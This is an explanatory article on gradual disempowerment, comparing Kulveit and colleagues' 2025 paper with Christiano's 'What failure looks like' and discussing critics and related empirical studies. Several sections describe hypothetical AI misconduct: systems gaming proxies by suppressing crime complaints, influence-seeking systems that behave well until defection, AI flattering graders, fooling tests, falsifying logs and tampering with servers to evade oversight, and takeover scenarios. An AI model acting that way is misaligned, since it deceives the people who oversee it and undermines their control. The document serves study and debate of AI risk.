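# Gradual disempowerment and the missing moment to intervene

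## How reasonable steps could add up to a loss of human influence

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over more of the work and thinking those institutions need. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over tasks and decisions in many small steps, each for an ordinary reason, until people had little say over what happens to them. This would not require the jump in AI ability or coordinated betrayal that leads to a sudden loss of control in most accounts of AI catastrophe.

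The best-known statement of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud posted on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025. They argue that the loss of human influence could be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in human extinction, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The 2025 argument was not the first to describe a slow failure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a related one in 2019 in "What failure looks like". Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the think tank the Future of Life Institute, described a path to extinction "with no single dramatic moment". In that version, AI systems with open-ended goals such as raising sales gather power for themselves. The 2025 argument does not depend on their doing so.

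### Six claims and two kinds of alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means that an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. Societal alignment is the degree to which a system such as an economy or a state produces what humans want. Their first claim is that today's systems are fairly well aligned, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, restates the six claims and offers some rough evidence for this one: humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution.

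Two kinds of alignment keep these systems serving human interests. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for human work and thought. An army needs soldiers who will obey, a treasury needs taxpayers who earn, and a factory owner needs workers fit enough to work. Those in charge therefore have a reason to keep people alive and tolerably content, whether or not they care about them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people find implicit alignment hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

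Societies have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, sometimes changing this radically within a few years. But they all still depended on human labour, so people kept some influence over them, and a system that failed to support basic human needs would eventually collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even this limit might disappear if AI displaced people from these systems.

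The other four claims build on this. If economies and states come to rely less on human labour and thinking, people become less able to keep them aligned, explicitly or implicitly, with what people want, and outcomes may drift. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would; 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make content more addictive. Problems in one system can worsen those in another, since economic power brings influence over policy and policy can create more economic power. If several systems drift at once, humans end up disempowered, no longer able to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

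The argument depends mostly on the claim about reliance. A critic can fairly point out that people keep the right to vote when they stop working, and that governments court pensioners. A defender can reply that explicit alignment depends on implicit alignment. Officials count the ballots, police and soldiers accept the result, and a government that ignored it would face strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps mutiny. If human officials, soldiers and workers were no longer needed, people could still vote, but a government that wished to ignore the result would have less to fear. This explains how the vote could weaken, but doesn't show that it must. A society that wrote strong protections into law before the work disappeared might keep them.

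Someone can accept that people would lose influence and still doubt that the loss would be a catastrophe. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than they are now, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment leads to extinction, and to argue for it Kulveit and colleagues rely on a further premise, that human flourishing takes a substantial amount of the world's resources. Systems that don't need people might use those resources for something else. 80,000 Hours allows that some futures of this general kind could look like a utopia managed by benevolent AI.

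The six authors published a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The prefix marks a paper that argues for a viewpoint. They reworded the abstract slightly, but it still describes how explicit and implicit alignment could weaken, how the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another, and how this could lead to a loss of human influence that people could not in practice reverse. The lay summary also repeats, almost word for word, the original paper's passage on why people might fail to coordinate.

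### From one firm's choice to a dependent public

Suppose that a financial firm lets an AI system do its trading and earns more than rivals who employ human traders. The rivals can copy it or shrink. Nobody feels disempowered at this stage. The early adopters "experience success", as 80,000 Hours puts it, and their success draws the others in. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face this sort of pressure, and those who resist to eventually lose their places to those who don't. A manager may see clearly where the trend leads and delegate to AI anyway, because one firm's refusal would not stop the rest.

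Going back gets harder with time. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and watches the share price plummet, because the AI had the better strategy. The board keeps its legal authority throughout, but it can't afford the losses that come from overruling the AI.

Companies are already reorganising work in a similar way, on a modest scale. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, report on an MIT study of more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. Across the uses of generative AI it examined, workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. For instance, some customer service representatives now oversee a bot's conversation with a customer instead of holding it themselves. The report opens with an engineering director who gradually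 used ChatGPT for more of his work, and it would be hard to say which step he should have refused. He began with playful questions, went on to have it rewrite emails and summarise documents, then used it to test and develop software, and was soon teaching his team what it could do.

The same study gives little support to the idea that such steps lead in any particular direction. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require, wide variation in how organisations used the technology, and considerable discretion for both employers and employees. They also see the change as part of a long history going back to the autopilots of the 1950s and the machinists who went from working a mill by hand to overseeing a computer-controlled one. This evidence counts against inevitability, at least so far. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the kind of competition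 Kulveit and colleagues describe would drive out cautious firms over years, and the MIT team was watching early experiments. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), a news report that discussed the study alongside the 2025 paper, rightly distinguished between them. The study covers changes in what workers do, while the paper describes a possible future without giving a probability or a timetable.

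Growth makes the shift harder to see in the figures people normally watch. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages rise before they collapse. While AI does some tasks and people do the rest, the human tasks limit production, so people who can do them earn more. Once AI can do those tasks too, these workers are no longer scarce, and wages fall towards the cost of the machine. Anyone who looked only at pay would take the years before the drop as proof that things were going well. Nobody has yet observed this fall in wages, so it remains a conjecture with a plausible mechanism.

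Employers and students who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to spend years and money on training for it, so human ability could fall behind sooner than it otherwise would. Armstrong and Shah recall that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said medical schools should stop training radiologists. If the schools had followed this advice, hospitals would have run short of radiologists and needed AI to do the work, whether or not it was ready.

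In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual decline ignore how people's beliefs about AI change what happens, much as a rumour of insolvency can break a sound bank. This criticism seems to need some qualification, since underinvestment in skills is one effect of such beliefs. But that effect pushes towards disempowerment, and Jedlička's larger complaint is that the scenarios leave out effects that push the other way.

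If wages do fall, the obvious remedy is to tax the profits of AI and pay everyone an income. People would keep their standard of living, but their income would come from a state that no longer depends on them. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives on something like oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's earnings, and can therefore neglect their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, which would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens had representation. With their income now decided by politics, people would need political influence more and have less leverage to back it up.

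The parallel is imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that predate the oil can survive it. But Norway, like every oil state, still needs people to staff its ministries, hospitals and army. A state that also staffed those with AI would depend less on its citizens than any rentier state ever has.

People might also use the state and cultural attitudes to protect their economic position, for example by restricting what companies may automate. But companies that gain from replacing workers have a reason to influence politics and public opinion, and their growing wealth gives them the means. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture as an analogy. They add that AI might give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise.

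### What "no clear point" could mean

An intervention point is an event, decision or date at which enough people agree that they must act, and can still act. CBS News covered the argument in October 2026 under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. One natural explanation for the difficulty is that gradual disempowerment has no clear intervention point, which can mean three different things.

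The lack of a moment to intervene can mean that no event marks the change, such as a coup, a crash or a day on which AI takes charge. It can mean that no single step is worth refusing, because each one's benefit outweighs its small downside. Or it can mean that even worried people never agree on when to act. These don't always occur together. Many countries have agreed on 18 as the voting age, even though a person's judgement changes little on that birthday. And people may still disagree about what to do after a dramatic event.

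Kulveit and colleagues assume a scenario in which AI advances and spreads without necessarily making any acute jump in capability. They do not try to show that no crisis would occur along the way. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason why there might be no event that marks the loss of control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. In that case, there would be no AI takeover to mark when the loss happened.

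The 2025 paper's argument that no step is worth refusing rests on competition, and it applies only to those who would bear the burden of refusing. A step may be well worth refusing for society as a whole but not for any of the firms or politicians able to refuse it. Chin and colleagues later described gradual disempowerment as an accumulation of local and often rational delegations, which fits this part of the argument well. Their description covers only the adoption of AI, however, while the 2025 paper puts more weight on what happens between systems.

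*Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answers "Not necessarily". This is mainly because pressures on each system spread to the others, so the same companies also put pressure on the state and culture that people would use to defend themselves. The paper gives little weight here to the lack of a catastrophe to rally around. Even people who noticed and objected could find that their means of acting on the objection had weakened.

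Kulveit and colleagues also hold that intervention is possible now, and they propose ways to measure and limit AI's influence. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they do not claim that there is no right moment to act.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A series of attractive steps can carry a society past a threshold it might have cared about. Suppose each step raises income by 2% and cuts the human share of decisions by 4% of what remains. After *n* steps, income is 1.02ⁿ times its starting level and the human share is 0.96ⁿ times its starting level. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from data.

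| Step | Income after the step (start = 100) | Human share before | Human share after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100% | 96% | 4.0 |
| 17 | 140 | 52.0% | 49.96% | 2.1 |
| 35 | 200 | 25.0% | 24.0% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 269 | 13.5% | 13.0% | 0.5 |

After 17 steps, income is up 40% and people have just lost their majority of influence. The seventeenth step reduces their influence by 2.1 points, compared with 4 for the first, and it adds more income because 2% of a larger income is a larger sum. Someone who weighed each step on its own would find the seventeenth more attractive than the first, and the fiftieth more attractive still.

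This example also shows the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment, if we crudely treat the human share of decisions as the share of income that humans direct. The income they direct falls by about 2% at each step, from 100 to 70 after seventeen steps, even though total income rises to 140. If the steps continued indefinitely, humans would eventually direct almost no income and would depend on whatever directed the rest for food. If each step instead raised total income by 5%, the income that humans direct would grow by 0.8% per step. Their share of the total would still shrink exactly as before, so the loss would be only relative.

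This example proves nothing about the world. It assumes that the gains never fade, that people never recover any influence and that nobody resists. It also assumes that a single number can measure influence, which means counting a decision about a spam filter the same as a decision to go to war. If such a number existed, a society could agree in advance to stop at 50%, so the arithmetic doesn't support the idea that people could never agree on a moment to intervene.

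Jedlička criticises the same assumption about resistance in the 2025 paper itself. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the danger and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas historical experience suggests there would be conflict, mobilisation and reversals. Adding resistance to the illustration changes the result considerably. If people win back, at each step, 4% of the influence they have lost so far, their share is still 62% after 17 steps and eventually levels off at one half.

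Kulveit and colleagues have an answer, since on their account people need influence to regain it. If the rate of recovery shrinks in proportion to the share people still hold, the decline is slower than in the original example but no longer levels off. The human share drops below half at the twenty-fifth step and keeps falling.

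## Comparison with Christiano's "What failure looks like"

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how he thought AI failure would probably happen. In Part I, people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In Part II, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and eventually stop cooperating. He meant this account to replace the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

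In both parts of "What failure looks like", Christiano assumes that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose their influence even if researchers solve it.

### Part I: goals that are easy to measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful to someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves the vote, because no quick test shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning can search a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't. Institutions try to use machine learning through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want.

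Suppose a city wants less crime and judges its police by reported crime. To use invented numbers, people commit 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. If an AI system in charge of policing prevented 1,000 crimes, reports would fall from 5,000 to 4,500. If it instead made complaints so tedious to file that victims reported only 40% of crimes, reports would fall to 4,000 without any crimes being prevented. A system trained to reduce reports would therefore prefer the second option.

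The city would probably catch the trick. It might add a survey of how safe residents feel, which would give the system an incentive to make them feel safe whether or not they were. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while, until society becomes too complex for people to find them by reasoning. People then use AI to find the repairs, and that AI also learns by trial and error to improve something measurable. In the end state he describes, law enforcement hides its failures, suppresses complaints, and manipulates or coerces citizens, while the figures show a safe city.

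In the same essay, wealth does not protect people. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect.

Christiano writes that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. This claim is about agreement, so millions of people could be worried and society could still have no point at which to intervene. In his scenario, much of the public vaguely senses that society has gone wrong, and populist movements push for reform without knowing quite what to reform. Some states slow down, then fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites can't agree on whether things are going badly, because people really are getting richer and the damage looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

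### Part II: systems that behave well for now

An influence-seeking system behaves well to gain influence, and stops when good behaviour no longer helps it do so. Developers could build one by accident. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well because people give more work and trust to systems that do. Its scores could look just like those of a system that aimed only to do the job.

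Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and the system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it's possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a concerted effort to prevent it.

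Removing influence-seeking behavior from AI systems would be difficult. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to get responsibility. Monitors also need to understand more than the systems they watch do. Once people can't keep up, they will need AI monitors, which might seek influence too.

The danger changes once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Before that, a system that misbehaved would risk losing its position. Afterwards, it may have more to gain from whatever follows a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the collapse to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations unlike their training, and frightened people make matters worse. (Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative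 risk, in which smaller AI harms first weaken society, also ends with a triggering event.) Control could also be lost without bloodshed if military leaders issue an order, the automated forces ignore it, and the attempt to regain control runs into the same problem. Everyone would recognise either event, but too late to do anything about it.

People might act sooner if they had a warning shot, a visible but survivable failure that convinces many people a danger is real. Christiano expects people to understand the risk in general beforehand, but not how large it is, and precautions may be expensive enough that people wait for clear proof. Suppose an automated company runs off with its customers' money. The authorities shut it down, the developers correct the flaw and the losses stay small. *What failure looks like* warns that if people handle every small failure this well, they may never see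 the medium-sized failure that would have justified the expensive precautions. Years without a serious incident would look the same whether AI systems had become trustworthy or had only learned which misbehavior people catch.

In a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) gave a further reason to doubt that failures would grow steadily worse in plain view. An AI that wants high scores might flatter the people who grade it, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs, or tamper with a server so that nobody can see what happened. At the extreme, it could disempower humanity so that nobody could ever lower its score. Anything less would fail to keep the score high if people later discovered it and marked it down. Christiano said it was unclear whether a low score would teach the AI to behave or only to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people detect.

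Christiano also said that if these problems are real, clear experimental evidence of them will probably arrive in advance. This somewhat weakens the worry about warning shots, since an experiment can reveal a danger without hurting anyone. But the evidence would still have to persuade the people who would pay for the precautions, and a laboratory result may persuade them less than a blackout would.

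### Where the accounts differ

| | Christiano, Part I | Christiano, Part II | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the loss | AI pursues proxies more effectively than people can reason about them | Training produces systems that seek influence | Institutions stop needing human work and thought |
| What is misaligned | AI systems, and the institutions that rely on proxies | AI systems | The economy, culture and the state |
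| Must the AI systems be misaligned? | Yes, though they need not plot against anyone | Yes, severely | No |
| Why people do not respond | They can't agree that things have gone wrong, and those who slow down fall behind | They lack a clear warning, then can't recover | They may not notice, and they lose the means to resist |
| Does it end in a sudden event? | No | Usually | Not necessarily |

Christiano is more explicit than Kulveit and colleagues about the lack of a moment when people recognize the problem. In Part I of his essay, people lose control because AI outthinks and manipulates them. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could lose control even if they understood their situation perfectly, because they would lose leverage once the economy and the state no longer depended on their participation.

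This affects which remedies would help. An honest AI adviser that everyone trusted would do a lot to counter the failure in Part I, since it could tell the city's residents that their police were hiding crimes. It would do less for people who already knew the truth but had no bargaining power. A general strike could make a government that depends on workers back down, but only if the workers could tell that something was wrong.

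### How much misalignment the argument needs

The 2025 paper originally cited Christiano's essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A reader objected online that the essay includes a sudden scenario, and Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, agreed and promised to fix the summary. The mistake is understandable because Christiano does reject one sudden story, in which an AI's abilities take its creators by surprise. Part II of the essay describes a sudden collapse, but by then people already know that AI is extremely powerful.

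*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the 2025 paper as an expansion of the "whimper", Christiano's name for the ending of Part I. Tom Davidson, who writes about AI risk, also sees the resemblance but draws a more critical conclusion from it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson thinks the argument is most distinctive when AI is persistently but only somewhat misaligned. He considers this case similar to Part I, perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI. If AI is badly misaligned, it may seek power, and the familiar takeover story applies. If it is very well aligned, Davidson doesn't think the argument works.

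Davidson tried to make the best case for this middle possibility. In the resulting scenario, anyone who wants to compete must use AI systems that give their users a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own ends. People who want to see what is happening can, but others deny it or come to believe it isn't bad. Davidson found the scenario coherent but much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

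One reason for doubt is that AI might not stay somewhat misaligned for long. Developers could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. Decently aligned systems would improve the alignment of the next generation, which would do still better work on the one after. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the research, which leads back to the takeover scenario. Davidson allows that partial misalignment could persist, for instance if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex.

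Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that the argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned in the usual sense. By that standard, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Davidson disagreed, and would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI met it.

The police example suggests why they might talk past each other. Suppose the police department wants low figures because its budget depends on them. An AI that faithfully served the department could suppress complaints, and the residents would be no better off than in Part I. The AI would be aligned with the department's wishes but not with the city's. Kulveit expects institutions to align AI with their own interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge, so on this view better technical alignment could make the residents'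 problem worse.

### From gradual loss to takeover

Gradual and sudden loss could also be stages of one process. Another of the paper's authors told a critic that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it raises the risk of takeover, much as races between AI developers do, but more generally. The author admitted that the paper doesn't develop this link and that the co-authors might not endorse all of the reply.

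Christiano's work offers a mechanism by which there could be no clear moment to intervene. In 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned on them at once. Christiano also imagined a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, do most of the monitoring of other AI systems and would fight any war. If all of those systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. Society would move from the first situation to the second by handing over many tasks to AI, and each handover might be sensible.

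Delegation doesn't by itself cause a takeover, since even Christiano's optimistic futures include a time when AI systems acting together could take over. People reach that time safely by waiting until they are confident that the systems won't try. But Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition puts those who wait at a disadvantage. So even someone who doubts that well-behaved AI could disempower humanity has a reason to worry about gradual delegation, because delegation makes a mistake about the AI's behaviour much harder to survive.

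### Whether there is time for a gradual loss

Both accounts assume that AI spreads widely through society before the worst happens. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano acknowledged that faster progress makes broad deployment less likely, and that with fast enough progress the outcome would start to look like the stereotypical AI catastrophe. The basic problems would be the same, but they would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Duvenaud summarised the 2025 paper as largely about a sustained period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, and accepted that faster progress "would be a good objection" to that scenario's plausibility.

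AI progress is now very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, that length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling every several months.

This measure doesn't show how quickly ministries, hospitals and armies will hand over their work, which the gradual argument depends on. But if AI keeps improving at this pace, it could surpass human experts while most states still rely on human officials, soldiers and taxpayers. People would then still have much of their leverage when the danger of a takeover became acute. They could lose control in one step, without the long decline that both slow accounts describe.

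Faster progress strengthens the case for expecting a sudden takeover first, but if none comes, it could also speed up gradual disempowerment. If AI soon surpasses experts, does what its developers want and never tries to take over, companies and governments would suddenly have far better substitutes for people than they have today. They might replace people in a few years instead of a few decades, which would leave less time to write protections into law.

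## Would people notice? The boiling-frog comparison and its critics

A slow loss of influence would give people years to object, so anyone who expects it to happen needs to explain why people wouldn't object. One common explanation is that people don't notice gradual change, which is often illustrated with the fable of the boiling frog. In the fable, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that is slowly heated stays until it cooks.

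People have told the boiling-frog story to warn about the Cold War, civil liberties and the climate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies it to AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which smaller AI harms add up and weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse. The frog story illustrates accumulative risk. In their paper, Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison only when they quote Kasirzadeh in a survey of related work.

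Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals steal identities through people's connected mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, people who no longer trust what they read start to riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

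The fable fits this scenario rather badly. People who lost their jobs or had their identities stolen would know it. But they might miss how the harms combine, because a society could probably survive mass unemployment, distrust or weak security alone. The scenario also ends with an event nobody could overlook, although by then it is too late to recover.

The biology behind the comparison is doubtful too. Some 19th-century experimenters reported that frogs stayed in the water if it warmed slowly enough, but modern biologists say a slowly heated frog becomes restless and leaves if it can.

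How frogs respond to slowly heated water doesn't settle anything about societies. A frog feels the heat on its skin and can jump out on its own. People learn who makes decisions through news, statistics and conversation, and they have to persuade one another before a government will act. They could be better or worse than frogs at noticing slow changes, and we can only find out which from evidence about people.

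### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Much of that evidence comes from climate research. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, call the frog story "apocryphal" but restate it as a testable hypothesis that people come to treat worsening conditions as normal and never correct them, even though they would have chosen in advance to avoid those conditions.

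The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. Since the 1980s, some places had warmed or cooled more than others, and the change also varied by time of year, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same temperature where it was new and where it had become common.

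People posted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But after a county had been unusually cold for about five years in a row, people no longer posted more about the cold. Interest in heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

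Extreme temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on the weather. To check whether people had simply adapted, by buying heaters or air conditioners, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

A little algebra shows why a steady trend could stay almost invisible. In the researchers' model, the temperature that feels normal in year *y* is a weighted average of past temperatures *T*:

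*B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)*, where the weights add up to 1.

If the temperature rises by *r* degrees every year, each year is warmer than the baseline by *r* times the average age of the remembered years. That age is five years if all the remembered years have equal weight, and lower if recent years have more. At 0.05 °C a year, people would feel a difference of at most 0.25 °C in any year, even after a century of warming had added 5 °C. Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future and found that, on average, 26% of years this century would seem cooler than normal.

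If people also compared their influence over society with what it was two to eight years ago, a slow decline would never look like much. But faster changes look larger, and AI is changing quickly. In December 2026, that baseline runs from late 2018 to late 2024. ChatGPT didn't exist for about four of those six years, so anyone using that baseline should find today's AI very strange.

However, they would find the technology strange, and a loss of influence may be harder to feel than heat. If an AI system answers someone's letter to a ministry instead of an official, the reply might be faster and more polite. Moore and colleagues also caution that they studied only average temperatures, and that people may be slower to get used to floods, storms and wildfires. The same could be true of mass layoffs.

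Even a memorable event may not change what people believe about its cause. In a survey of 1,605 people reported in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, record hot days made people more likely to think that daytime heat had been worse in 2022 than in earlier years, but had no significant effect on whether they believed in climate change. People might likewise remember losing their jobs to AI without concluding that humans were losing control of the economy.

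### Giving a gradual change a date

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze often enough for residents to skate on it. A Princeton student looking for local effects of climate change found that it had gone several years without freezing over and that people missed skating. The town had not had dramatic floods or wildfires, but residents could easily tell whether the lake had frozen.

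The student's discovery contributed to the experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes how the researchers showed more than 700 people the climate history of a fictional town. Some participants saw a graph of winter temperatures, while others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the data so that both graphs had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake data thought that climate change had affected the town more, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and even thought that the temperature had changed more. Data from real lakes gave similar results.

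In another experiment, the researchers asked about 400 people whether they could see a sudden shift in the data and, if so, in which year. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a shift and agreed more closely on the year. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying change was gradual.

This finding is some evidence that a gradual process can have a moment that people agree on. The moment may depend on what someone chooses to measure. For example, a report that AI now decides 64% of an office's applications for disability benefits, up from 61%, might attract little attention, while a report that no human read any of the applications the same office rejected this year might cause a scandal.

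The experiments don't show that this would happen. Participants looked at a graph that a researcher gave them, and they had no financial reason to doubt it. Companies that profit from automation could publish the percentages without mentioning the rejected applications. The researchers also left it to future work to test whether clearer graphs lead people to act.

### Conversations that users rated highly

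In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for disempowerment in real conversations with AI. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the 2025 paper about gradual disempowerment. The other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant they studied.

Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. This is different from losing influence over the economy or the state. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values could count as empowered. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count as disempowerment either, since someone with GPS can manage without knowing how to navigate by the stars.

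The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower someone. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily.

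About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, then came back to ask what to say next.

These figures are rough. The researchers checked the classifier against human judgements, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. But the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a rating that was one level off could still be badly wrong.

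The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI. Most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

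Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then feeling that "it wasn't me". These ratings may not show that people generally notice this kind of harm, because the classifier often identified it from expressions of regret and so would tend to miss people who hadn't noticed.

Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more comfortable asking for personal advice, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about simple failures as the models improved, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the rated data.

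High ratings could create a problem if companies train AI to earn them. The researchers tested a model that scores answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering behaviour from an assistant. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did little to increase or reduce how often the assistant behaved this way.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people can like an interaction that takes something away from them. It is weaker evidence about whether a society would notice. A user who wants help with a difficult message and gets it has a good reason to be pleased, and some people may want to defer. Friends may also notice that the messages sound odd even if the user doesn't, and researchers can study the conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did.

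Sharma and colleagues suggest how effects in individual conversations could spread to society. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. The study's data don't test this, but if it happened, the drift could begin while humans still appeared to be doing the work.

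### A public that fights back

Jedlička faults the gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance, and expects much of that resistance to depend on how people interpret events. If a company lays people off, for instance, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was responsible. People who lose out could form an anti-AI movement, and those whose jobs depend on the AI industry could organise against them.

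The conflict could begin before AI is powerful enough to justify it. The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society's behavior caused by people's expectation that this point will arrive. The reaction would have to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. A prediction that AI will take over could then prevent the takeover, and the break would give people a clear moment to act.

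Jedlička somewhat overstates how much the scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh draws accumulative risk as a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries, and describes citizens who resist surveillance but whose governments then increase it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues therefore all consider resistance but expect it to fail. It seems fairer to object that they say too little about resistance in the early years, when companies still need workers and governments still need human police.

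Jedlička's argument has some historical support. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Both groups plainly noticed what was happening to them and resisted. But Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, so they are weaker evidence that resistance works.

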